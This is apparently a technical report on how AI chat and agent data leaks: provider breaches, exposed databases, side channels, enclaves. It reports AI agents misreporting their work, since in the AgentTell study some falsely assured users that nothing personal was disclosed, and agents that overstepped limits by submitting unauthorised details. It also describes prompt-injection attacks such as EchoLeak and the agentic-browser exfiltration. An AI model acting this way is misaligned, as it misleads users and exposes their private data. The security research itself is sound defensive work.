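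Users can also publish a chat by mistake. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users who shared a conversation through a link could tick a box that made it discoverable by search engines, but many who ticked it evidently did not understand what it did. Fast Company found about 4,500 such conversations on Google, some with intimate personal details, and OpenAI withdrew the option the next day. In August, Forbes found more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok in search results. Grok's share button created a public page without warning users that search engines could list it.

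### Databases and storage without a lock

In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's internet-facing systems and within minutes found a database that accepted commands without a password. One table held over a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January, with users' chats and secret keys in plain text. An intruder could have taken control of the database and possibly copied other files from the server. Wiz listed the tables, stopped there to avoid intruding further, and told DeepSeek, which promptly blocked access.

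Nobody has published the number of users affected, and a million log lines could come from far fewer people. It is also unknown whether anyone else found the database first. The Berlin regulator later complained about DeepSeek's data transfers to China, but hosting this database in Frankfurt would not have made it any less exposed.

A similar fault exposed far more data in October 2026. The news site Cybernews found an open storage folder belonging to 302.ai, a platform that gives customers access to many companies' models. The folder contained 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information (Tech Times UK, *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files*, 2026). It also held business documents (Abdullahi, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, 2026). Cybernews did not confirm that anyone had misused the data.

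### Break-ins at companies that run models

In both cases, the only known visitors were the people who reported the fault. In autumn 2026, thieves took customers' data from several companies that run models for others.

Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered a break-in on 6 October. A well-known criminal group had stolen account and billing information and secrets, such as the keys that programs use to log in. A second attack began on 23 October at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The next day, the intruders used that company's systems to reach the machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). They took datasets and billing records. Fireworks said that the first breach affected a "limited number" of accounts and that it had notified the affected customers.

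One of those customers was Notion, which makes software that companies use for shared notes and documents. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion about a theft that seemed to involve only artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks the day after. But the files already stolen turned out to include real chats with Notion's AI assistant. Notion began notifying customers on 9 November, more than two weeks after the intruders reached the development machines.

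According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the theft affected under 1% of its workspaces. Most of the chats had no label identifying their author or company, and these excluded the results of tool calls, which make up much of what an agent reads. But the text of a chat can still identify its author, and people also paste credentials into chats. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) says Notion had reported by 17 November that the data exposed keys to other companies' services.

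Fireworks had agreed in its contract with Notion not to keep the data. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) quotes Notion's finding that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Notion could not have seen the retention from outside, and most of its customers had probably never heard of Fireworks. Notion used Fireworks partly to sort chats for a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. It has since disabled that feature and stopped running open-weight models through Fireworks.

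Together AI, another host of open-weight models, leaked customers' prompts when its own coding agent published a credential among some public code. The credential gave access to a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The company kept samples of requests to three models there for software testing, mainly from four days in June and July 2026. An outsider used the credential to download the samples before Together removed it, according to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that the outsider also tried secrets found in the prompts. Five of these were decoys planted by security researchers.

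### Two million prompts with bait

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November, describes a test with decoys by the security company Dragos, where Moore is head of research. From July to November, his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Every prompt contained unique web links and working login keys for empty accounts on Amazon's cloud. Because each key appeared in only one prompt, anyone who tried it revealed which prompt they had read and which service had received it.

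Attackers were copying data at three hosting providers, starting in mid-July at the first, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, along with a couple of hundred keys. They tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add their own users. Dragos believes they almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the same systems handled both (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

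Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. As *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026) points out, the thieves must have been copying requests as they entered the provider's systems. Deleting prompts after the model answers does not protect against that. In two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests had carried a zero data retention setting.

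Three is a minimum for the services Dragos tested, because the method detects only people who use the bait. A thief who read payroll pages but ignored the keys would go undetected. Dragos did not name the three providers, but the decoys in Together's stolen samples suggest that Together may be one of them. Adding its case to Dragos's three could therefore count the same breach twice.

Many of these requests travel through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' prompts to a pool of hosting providers. On 22 November it removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company notified customers who might be affected and is adapting Dragos's method for continuous checks. It requires providers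 to pass validation before regaining the label.

On 8 November, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program that runs models, and gained control of one of NEAR AI's servers. From there, the intruder downloaded the account details of about 100 users and retrieved the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 agents. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder could also have observed requests while the server was processing them, including those in its "confidential mode", but does not say that this happened. NEAR AI has fixed the flaw and replaced the affected credentials.

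NEAR AI sells protected hardware as a safeguard against this kind of observation. Requests in confidential mode ran on that hardware, but the 18 agents ran outside it, on an older system that the company had not yet retired.

### Resellers and providers that read prompts themselves

Sometimes the company that handles the prompt misuses it. Dragos also tested a marketplace where the cheapest seller gets each request. A seller there can read and keep customers' prompts just by switching on logging. The sellers Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried the logins in the bait. The manufacturer's agent could end up using this marketplace if a developer picked the lowest price for a model. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the affair, notes that a request can pass through several such intermediaries, each of which can read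 the full prompt and answer.

Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab's systems had extracted web addresses from more than half the prompts sent to the lab's models. They did so for about two thirds of the requests that asked for no data collection or zero retention.

The Chinese model developer MiniMax responded to OpenRouter's announcement on 24 November. It said its security monitoring had copied web addresses from some forwarded requests into a log and automatically opened some of them, including addresses from requests marked for zero retention. MiniMax said it had stopped this on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the addresses. It found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties.

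A web address can be as sensitive as the page it opens, because many file-sharing services create links that open a document without a login. A system that follows such a link in a payroll email may retrieve a sick note. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, treated the risk more seriously than MiniMax did and advised customers to assume that any secrets they had sent to three of those models had leaked.

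### Suppliers and connected software

An attack on the analytics company Mixpanel in November 2025 shows that a leak may contain little if the supplier never receives prompts. OpenAI used Mixpanel to measure traffic on its developer website. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI data may have been exposed after a cyberattack*, Mixpanel detected a text-message phishing campaign on 8 November and learned the next day that an attacker had exported data. It gave OpenAI a copy of the data on 25 November.

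The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no chats, prompts, passwords or keys. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives no number of people affected. OpenAI first described them as API users, then added in December that they included some ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. Such a leak would help someone write a convincing fake email to the manufacturer's developers, but would reveal nothing about its employees' illnesses.

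Attackers can also reach a provider through the free software its developers build on. After an attack on TanStack, a widely used set of code packages, OpenAI had to replace the keys that certify its Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android apps as genuine. A similar compromise of the Axios package potentially exposed the keys for OpenAI's Mac apps. OpenAI found no evidence of misuse in either case. Someone with such a key could pass off a malicious program as the ChatGPT app, which receives any page a user shares with it.

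A breach of a tool connected to company systems can do more damage than a breach of an analytics service. Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, held tokens that let it read its customers' records in Salesforce, a widely used database for sales and support. Attackers stole the tokens and used them to copy records between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google's threat intelligence team estimated that they took records from more than 700 organisations. The attackers searched the copies for passwords and cloud keys that customers had included in support requests. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

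The attackers did not need any employee's password, because a token works much like the login cookie in a remote browser. If an agent held tokens for the HR portal, the mailbox and the spreadsheet, a thief who stole them would gain access to all three.

Browser extensions can collect AI chats without any break-in. In December 2025, the security company Koi found that Urban VPN Proxy, a free Chrome extension with more than six million users, copied their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants and sent them to its operator's servers. The operator had added this function in a July 2025 update, which existing users received automatically. The extension's privacy policy mentioned the collection of AI prompts, but many people had presumably installed the VPN for privacy. The same month, OX Security found two extensions, with about 900,000 users in total, that sent ChatGPT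 and DeepSeek chats to a third party's server. Neither the choice of AI provider nor the provider's promises can prevent this kind of leak, because the extension copies the chat on the user's own computer.

### Confidential emails in Copilot

Companies can label an email "confidential" and set a rule that stops Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing anything with that label. In early 2026, the rule failed for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Copilot Chat summarised them because of what Microsoft called a "code issue", according to Telkom University's *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*. Customers reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that a sent message often contains the thread it replies to, so incoming mail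 was probably affected too.

Microsoft confirmed the fault publicly on 18 February and said it had deployed a fix. It emphasised that nobody had seen information they were not already authorised to see. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) objects that this misses the reason companies use the labels.

The clerk could already open the emails in their own Sent folder, so a summary told them nothing new, and there is no evidence of a leak to outsiders. But the company had set Copilot to exclude those emails, and Copilot processed them anyway. A manufacturer that relies on labels to keep its lawyers' advice away from an agent would have had no protection for its replies during those weeks.

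### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Language models can't reliably tell a legitimate request from a trick, because the user's instructions and the text they read reach them as one stream of tokens. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in a web page, document or message, hoping the model will follow them. To steal data this way, the attacker needs the model to read the hostile text, to have private information in its context or be able to fetch it, and to have a way to send that information out. An agent working through a mailbox full of outside messages can easily meet all three conditions.

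In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack that used an email with hidden instructions to extract confidential information from Microsoft 365 Copilot. If an employee later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved that email as a source, the instructions could make it put confidential information in a link that the employee's software loaded without a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before publication and said it knew of no affected customers.

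Agents that control a browser have more ways to fetch and send information. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes successful attacks on several such products, which the security firm does not name because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure. The agents fetched pages with the user's login cookies, so text on one site could lead them to read private data on another and pass it to the attacker. In one test, the user asked for a summary of the latest Instagram direct message, and the agent followed instructions in that message and gave away contact names or parts of other messages.

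The usual defences worked poorly. The models' safety training was "not a real obstacle in practice", and the researchers got around limits on which sites an agent could contact by sending data out through requests that looked harmless, such as a web search.

Ordinary browsers addressed a related problem decades ago with the same-origin policy, which normally prevents a script on one website from reading data on another. Trail of Bits proposes a version for agents. An agent that has read no sites could contact any address, and an agent that has read one site could contact only that site. After reading two or more, it could contact none, because nobody can tell which site influenced its next step.

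This rule would stop the data theft, but it would also stop the payroll task. The clerk's agent needs the HR portal, the mailbox and the spreadsheet, and under a strict version of the rule it would have to stop after reading two of them. The firm's simplest short-term measure, running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins, has the same drawback. The manufacturer could restore some access by having the clerk log in to each sensitive site again in that browser, or by giving the agent a narrow tool for each service.

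These findings prove that the attacks work, but not that criminals have used them on payroll data. The lack of known victims is weak evidence of safety, because a theft may leave only an ordinary-looking web request in a log.

### How many leaks depended on location

The table sorts the cases that involved users' data by their main fault.

| Case | What happened to the data | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
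| Samsung staff and ChatGPT, 2023 | Sent to the provider | User's decision |
| Shared ChatGPT and Grok chats, 2025 | Exposed | User's decision, with unclear settings |
| Coding assistant and passwords, 2026 | Leaked by the agent | Access |
| DeepSeek's database, 2025 | Exposed | Access |
| 302.ai's storage, 2026 | Exposed | Access |
| Fireworks AI and Notion, 2026 | Taken | Access |
| Together AI, 2026 | Taken | Access |
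| Three hosts in Dragos's test, 2026 | Taken | Access |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Taken, but no chats | Access |
| Salesloft's Drift, 2025 | Taken | Access |
| Marketplace sellers, 2026 | Read by the sellers | Unwanted collection or retention |
| MiniMax's monitoring, 2026 | Web addresses logged and opened | Unwanted collection or retention |
| Browser extensions, 2025 | Taken | Unwanted collection or retention |
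| NEAR AI, 2026 | Taken | Software |
| Copilot and confidential emails, 2026 | Processed against the customer's rules | Software |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Demonstrated by researchers | Software |
| Agentic browsers | Demonstrated by researchers | Software |

None of the 17 cases depended on the country where the servers were located. Eight were mainly access failures, four were software faults, three involved unwanted collection or retention, and two began with a user's decision. Retention also contributed to four of the access failures (DeepSeek, 302.ai, Fireworks and Together), because the exposed or stolen chats were stored copies.

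Some of these labels are debatable. For example, Dragos has not published how the attackers got into the three hosts, and they may have exploited a software flaw. But location would not be the main fault under any plausible labelling, because an intruder on the internet can reach a server in Frankfurt as easily as one in Ohio.

The public record is a biased sample of leaks. Security companies such as Wiz, Koi and Dragos look for the faults their methods can find and have a commercial reason to publicise them. An open database is easy to spot from outside, while an employee who reads customers' chats without permission may leave evidence only in the provider's own logs. The three hosts in Dragos's test had not noticed their breaches, so untested companies may also have been breached without noticing. Even when a breach is known, it may not be made public, and OpenRouter notes that some affected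 providers have published nothing.

Incident databases can misdate leaks. OECD's *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists the 2023 uploads under June 2026. Anyone counting entries by date would mistake them for a new leak.

The bias is greatest for the cases where location and ownership would matter most. A provider that hands over transcripts under a secret court order or an intelligence directive does not publish an incident report, so such disclosures would be missing from the table even if they were common.

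## What leaks through traffic patterns and the agent's own actions

Information can also leak without a break-in or a stored copy. Someone watching an encrypted connection can draw conclusions from the size and timing of the data, and a website's operator can do so from what the agent clicks.

### What an observer sees on an encrypted connection

The payroll agent's requests cross the office Wi-Fi, the internet provider's network and usually several others. The operators of these networks cannot read the requests, but they can see which computers are communicating and the size, time and direction of each packet (a small unit of data). The usual encryption methods hardly disguise size:

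size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant

Chatbots make traffic patterns more revealing because they usually stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model generates it. The packet sizes then vary with the lengths of the words.

McDonald and Bar Or (*Whisper Leak*, 2025) tested whether traffic patterns reveal the topic of a question. They sent 28 models 100 wordings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each one 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the encrypted answers and trained classifiers to identify the money laundering conversations, holding out 20 of the wordings for testing. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models, on a measure that accounts for both missed target conversations and false alarms. Google's models scored 82–84% and Amazon's 71–78%.

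A real eavesdropper would have to search far more unrelated traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For the same 17 models, the classifier would still find a fifth of the target conversations without a false alarm, and half for eight of them. These projections are fragile because the test was too small to measure false alarms as rare as one in 10,000. For four other models in the group, the share of alarms that are correct drops from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half the conversations, and one false alarm among about 2,300 test questions would be enough to cause that drop. On the other hand, the classifiers improved with more training data, and the researchers did not test longer conversations, which might reveal more.

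According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced countermeasures. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each streamed piece of an answer. In a test on one model, this lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical, though it is judging its own fix. Sending five tokens at a time worked well for most models but lowered the attack's score on GPT-4o mini only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Inserting fake packets had a similar effect on that model and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. The models tested are all now old, so the results don't show how well current services hide these patterns.

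An agent's tool use adds its own traffic patterns. When it generates an image, for example, it sends a short text, pauses, then sends a large burst of data. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used such patterns to identify custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks. Its system, AgentPrint, divides a traffic recording into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes travelling in each direction. A neural network then recognised five kinds of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy and identified which of 50 GPTs was in use with 86.7% accuracy.

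Zhang and colleagues also guessed people's occupations from the GPTs they used. For simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, their top three guesses from 12 occupational groups included the right one 73.9% of the time. Random guessing would do so 25% of the time. The figure was 58.9% across all occupations, and 69.1% for 49 real people, based on the GPTs they said they preferred.

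AgentPrint's eavesdropper needs earlier recordings of the GPTs' traffic, must detect when a session starts, and assumes that the person uses one GPT at a time and does nothing else online. The test prompts were also written to trigger each GPT's special functions. AgentPrint identified the right category for 43% of single questions and 16% of questions in longer conversations when Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) adapted it to other agents in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*. Many services already group tokens and pad packets, but this does not hide long pauses and large bursts. Hiding those would take dummy traffic or deliberate delays, which make the service slower or more expensive.

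An eavesdropper at the German manufacturer could therefore probably tell that someone there uses an agent, and perhaps what kind of work it does. Neither study suggests that the eavesdropper could learn which employee has a slipped disc.

### Response times from a shared cache

A response starts sooner when the request begins with text that is already in the provider's prompt cache. If customers share a cache, an attacker can send a guess and time the response. A fast response suggests that someone else recently sent text with the same beginning. The attacker could in principle recover more of that text by extending the guess step by step.

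The match has to start at the first token, so an attacker testing a guess about a payroll page would also need the exact instructions that the agent sends before it. Standard templates, such as a customer record in which only the name and account number change, are easier targets. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) adds that the strength of the timing signal depends on the length of the shared text, model size, hardware and system load.

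Providers can prevent this by giving each customer a separate cache, so that a guess can match only text from the attacker's own organisation. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested 17 providers in autumn 2024 and detected caching at 8, of which 7 shared the cache among all their customers. A year later, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found no sharing between accounts that connected to them directly.

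Cache sharing returned when requests went through OpenRouter, which used its own account at each provider, so the providers treated its customers as one organisation. At Groq, every test request from one OpenRouter customer matched text that another had sent. Fahey did not need to time these responses, because Groq reports how many tokens came from the cache. Response times revealed the sharing at Fireworks. At OpenAI, 4.8% of the requests matched. The sharing disappeared when customers used their own provider accounts through OpenRouter.

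Fahey used random letters and already knew the first 95% of each text, so the tests prove that customers shared a cache but do not recover a stranger's prompt. Separating customers' caches still leaves a smaller risk. If the manufacturer's staff share one account, a colleague could use it to test guesses about the clerk's requests.

### What the agent's clicks reveal to other websites

The same-origin policy restricts a website's scripts, but the agent carries what it read on one site into its work on the next. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, September 2026) measured how often this affects the agent's clicks.

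Every session included the instruction "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details." The agent first completed a task on a site that showed a private fact about the user. It then did a second task on another site, which offered one option for each possible fact and a general option that worked just as well. In one session, for example, the agent read that the user was an officer of a trade union, then registered them for a community event, which it could do through the union or without naming an organisation. Agents that had read about the user's affiliation chose the matching organisation in 90.3% of sessions.

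Across 20 kinds of private fact and six models, agents revealed the fact through the options they chose in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. When they had read a different fact, they chose the same options in only 1.2% of sessions, so the choice depended on what they had read. Agents still revealed the fact in 56.7% of the 1,383 sessions in which they had noted that they would not share it. In 34.5% of all sessions with a leak, the agent ended by falsely assuring the user that it had disclosed nothing personal, so users can't rely on the agent's report to find out what a website learned.

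Agents were much better at hiding which bank or health provider the user had than at hiding the user's occupation or subscription plan. They also leaked more when the first task required them to use the fact, largely because they were then more likely to write it in their notes.

Some agents recognized that a click can reveal information, even though the instruction did not say so. In one session, Gemini reasoned that opening the guide to the user's subscription plan would reveal the plan, and chose general help instead. One can still object that users often want the option that suits them. A more serious limitation is that Shahriar and colleagues used simple, invented websites and an agent that kept its whole history.

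Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* describes a similar problem on Amazon and eBay. In 1,080 runs of shopping tasks, agents were given some irrelevant personal details, such as the user's divorce. They revealed more through clicks and other choices than through typed text. Privacy instructions did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. Removing the irrelevant details beforehand reduced the exposure and raised task success by up to 17.9%. Brave markets its browser as private, and the models it tested are old, but it ran the tests on real websites.

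In the payroll task, the agent might read a sick note about a slipped disc and then look up the sick pay rules on a health insurer's website. If it opens the page on back injuries instead of the general guide, the insurer's log records that page request together with the manufacturer's IP address.

### Forms that ask for too much

A form can also lead an agent to disclose information outright. In November 2026, *GapLeak* tested this with job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical intake forms. The user gave the agent a short summary for the task, but the agent could also open more sensitive records, such as the user's full order history. The form required one detail that was missing from the summary and described optional details as helpful. It contained no hidden instructions, so this was not prompt injection. Many agents searched the sensitive records for the missing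 detail and then submitted other information they found there.

Across three agents and six models, unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37%. This figure combines two scores for completed tasks, so it is not the share of sessions that leaked. The scores were 36.2% for the user's own sensitive information, weighted partly by how sensitive it was, and 38.6% for information about other people, such as relatives and fellow travellers. Both depend on a strict definition that counts every unnecessary optional field an agent fills in as unauthorised. A patient may well want to name a family member on a medical form, and agents almost always did so even when the form did not encourage it.

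Some agents made up the missing detail instead. In the job application, three models invented an email address every time. This protected the user's records, but in a payroll system an invented value could cause a wrong payment.

The researchers compared two defences. One used only an instruction to apply the principle of least privilege, which limits an agent to the access its task requires. The instruction listed the sources the agent could open and the fields it could fill in, and told it to leave other fields blank. This eliminated disclosure in the medical task but had little effect on job applications. Overall, the share of tasks completed fell from 52.8% to 29.8%, partly because some agents became so cautious that they entered "N/A" in required fields.

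The other defence used a separate model to check the completed form just before submission. It cleared any optional field whose content did not come from the user's summary. This reduced disclosure of the user's information from 32.4% to 1.2% and of other people's from 43.9% to 1.4%, while task completion stayed at 65%. The researchers tested the check with only one agent and three models. It also could not clear required fields, where GPT-5.4 sometimes put sensitive details, such as an employer's name in the field for work experience.

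The check keeps information from reaching the website but, like human approval, happens after the model's provider has already received it. If the checking model is also remote, its provider receives the unfiltered form too. The check cannot stop the leaks described in *AgentTell*, because clicking a revealing option leaves no text to remove.

### Building a profile from web requests

A series of clicks can reveal more than a single one. In the November 2026 study by Liang and colleagues, an attacker places a link on a page the agent is likely to read. The link leads to a site that offers references on several topics, and the agent opens the one that best fits its task. Each choice leads to a set of narrower topics, and the attacker's server records each choice. A language model then uses these records to reconstruct the user's question and, over several conversations, builds a profile that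 can include the user's location, employment and interests.

The researchers tested four agents with three models each. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 if an attacker finds every fact and makes no wrong guesses. The attack scored 0.89 for the topics of single questions and 0.80 for profiles, and needed about six of the agent's choices per question. In a test with one agent, replacing its choices with random ones lowered the score for question topics from 0.81 to 0.10, which shows that the attack relied on the agent's behaviour and not just on good guesses by the language model. Four existing defences lowered the scores by at most 0.03, because they look for malicious instructions or sensitive text, and these requests contained no sensitive text.

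The conditions favoured the attacker. Liang and colleagues used a saved copy of the web, placed the link on about 2,600 pages that the agents had opened early in trial runs, and gave the agents open-ended research tasks. Even so, up to 26% of the conversations with one agent left no usable trail. A payroll agent limited to three approved sites would be much harder to lure away, although a link in an email could still lure it if it is allowed to open outside pages.

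The team's own defence downloads every link on an outside page and lets the agent choose among the local copies. This lowered the profile score to 0.39 because the attacker could no longer tell which pages the agent wanted, but it required over four times as many downloads. The defence would be risky in a mailbox, where opening a link may confirm an appointment or cancel a subscription.

### Which leaks remain with a local model

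Running the model on the clerk's laptop removes the traffic between the agent and a provider, but the agent's website visits still cross the internet. Liang and colleagues re-tested an earlier attack that uses the sequence of sites an agent visits to infer what it is researching. The attack scored 0.73 for single questions but only 0.08 for longer conversations.

Running the model itself does not stop a company's agent from leaking information through its choices, because a website receives the same click wherever the model runs. Shahriar and colleagues tested six models, and all three of the open-weight ones, which a company could run itself, leaked. These came from the Qwen, GLM and Kimi families. *GapLeak* tested only proprietary models, as did Liang and colleagues, but their attacks do not depend on where the model runs.

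| Leak | Who learns something | With a local model |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a streamed answer | Anyone watching the connection to the provider | Gone on a laptop; confined to the company network on an office server |
| Type of agent and its tools | Anyone watching the connection to the provider | Mostly gone, but visits to websites remain visible |
| Timing of a shared cache | Other users of the cache | Gone for outsiders; possible among colleagues who share a server |
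| Revealing clicks | The website's operator | Remains |
| Excessive answers in forms | The website's operator | Remains |
| Profile from web requests | An attacker whose link the agent follows | Remains |

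## Computing on data the server's operator cannot read

A language model has to work on readable text, so anyone who controls an ordinary model server can read what an agent sends it, such as a payroll page. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an isolated area of a computer. The hardware prevents even the operating system and administrators from accessing the enclave's memory. The model still processes plain text, but only inside the enclave. Through remote attestation, the hardware gives the client signed evidence of which software the enclave is running, so the client can check the software before sending any data.

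CPUs were the first processors to offer enclaves, but large models usually need GPUs as well. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support enclaves, as Biderman, Narayan and Ré of Stanford University explain in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025).

### One confidential request

*OpenPcc* (2026) documents an open-source prototype that combines an Intel processor with an H100 GPU. The payroll agent could, for example, send this prototype the page with the March absences.

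The server first starts in protected mode. The processor creates a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on part of the real one, and encrypts its memory with a key that the server's other software never receives. This prevents an administrator from copying the page out of memory in readable form. The GPU starts in its own confidential mode, which encrypts traffic between the two chips, including the page.

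The hardware then measures the software by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. It signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. Without the signature, an ordinary server could pass for an enclave by sending a copy of the right hash. In OpenPcc, a verification service run by Intel checks the evidence from both chips and issues one signed token.

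The agent's client software checks the token's signature, confirms that nobody can debug the enclave, and compares the fingerprint with a value the service has published. Without this comparison, the token would prove only that some program is running in an enclave, and that program might save every page it receives.

Next, the client and the server agree on an encryption key. The server has chosen a secret number a and published A = aG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. The client chooses its own secret number b and sends B = bG. Both can now calculate the same value and derive the key from it:

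aB = bA = abG

An eavesdropper who sees only A and B cannot feasibly calculate the key. If the two parties sent the key openly instead, anyone on the network could decrypt the page.

An attacker between the two could still forward the enclave's genuine token along with the attacker's own public key, and then decrypt whatever the client sends. To prevent this, the token also contains a hash of the server's public key A joined to n, a number that the verifier uses only once:

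H(n ‖ A)

The client recalculates this hash from the public key it received. If someone has swapped the key, the two values differ and the client stops.

The client encrypts the page and sends it through a gateway, which can read the destination but not the page. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a weaker arrangement, in which the provider decrypts the request before passing it to the enclave and so can read the page. If the encryption had extended into an enclave, the thieves in the Dragos test would have obtained only ciphertext.

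The enclave decrypts the page, runs the model and encrypts the answer with the same key. If the answer left unencrypted, the gateway could read the date that the agent is about to type into the spreadsheet. In OpenPcc's design, the enclave also deletes the page and the keys and values that the model computed from it before replying, since an intruder could otherwise find them later. An agent's task then takes much more computation, because the server cannot reuse earlier work. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, the server would have to process all 1.72 million tokens.

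### Who can check the software

A client learns little from a program's fingerprint unless someone independent knows what the program does. The best evidence is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same public source code and get an identical program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend this as one option. They also accept an arrangement in which only the model's owner and the cloud company can read the code, so the customer has to trust the model's owner.

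Enclaves can also hide a model's parameters from the cloud company that hosts it. This use is independent of hiding customers' prompts from the model's provider, so a provider could truthfully advertise "confidential computing" for its model and still read those prompts.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its devices, and ran it on its own chips. In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs (*Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). Apple promises to publish all the programs for outsiders to inspect, and gives researchers access to live servers in a research mode. Its devices accept only software that Apple has approved.

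*OpenPcc* objects that on Apple's own chips, the company that runs the service also vouches for the hardware. The version of the service in Google's data centres partly answers this objection, because Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. Google and Apple also built an open-source version of the software that runs beneath the virtual machines, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

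Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that gives outsiders less to check. The user's device verifies the first server, which verifies the next, and so on to the machines that run the model. Google's servers check one another against internal reference values. Google publishes fingerprints of its programs and had an outside auditor review the design, but as of November 2025 it had not yet let experts inspect the attestation evidence, though it planned to.

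Stanford's protocol uses public code, but the researchers tested it on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where part of the virtual machine's software is closed source, so their demonstration still required trust in Microsoft. They also warn that nobody has audited the protocol.

| Design | Who can verify the software | Is the code public? | Models served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic (2025) | Depends on who may read the code | The paper contains design principles, not software | None |
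| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Outside researchers | Programs published, source code only partly | Apple's own models |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Auditors; others see fingerprints | Not for the whole service | Gemini |
| Stanford's protocol (2025) | The client, except for Azure's closed software | Yes | Open-weight models, such as Qwen and Gemma |
| *OpenPcc* (2026) | The client, through Intel's service | Yes, as a prototype | Llama 3 8B |

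*OpenPcc* also scores seven designs on seven properties and gives its own design full marks. That score is too generous, because the prototype still reveals users' IP addresses to the gateway, and outsiders cannot yet rebuild its complete system and get the same fingerprint. Google gets full marks for separating the service's operator from the party that vouches for the hardware, although according to the paper Google is both.

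### The cost in speed

An enclave usually slows a model by a few per cent if the software is suitable, but the loss can exceed a third if it is not. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 models on Intel processors and an NVIDIA H100 GPU in *Confidential LLM Inference*. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested larger models on up to eight newer B200 GPUs, with the protection on and off on the same machine. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, which appears to have a commercial interest in the technology.

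In the table, throughput is the amount of work a server completes per second for all its users, and latency is the time one user waits.

| Test | Model | Hardware | Lower throughput | Higher latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | One Intel processor | About 5–11% | Under 20% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B | One H100 | 4–8% | Not reported |
| Biderman and colleagues | Qwen, 32B | One H100 | 0.3% | Under 1% with long inputs |
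| *OpenPcc* | Llama 3, 8B | One H100 | 3.8% (median) | 6.7% to the first token (median) |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3, 8B | One B200, standard software | 34–39% | 58% to the first token with 64 simultaneous requests |
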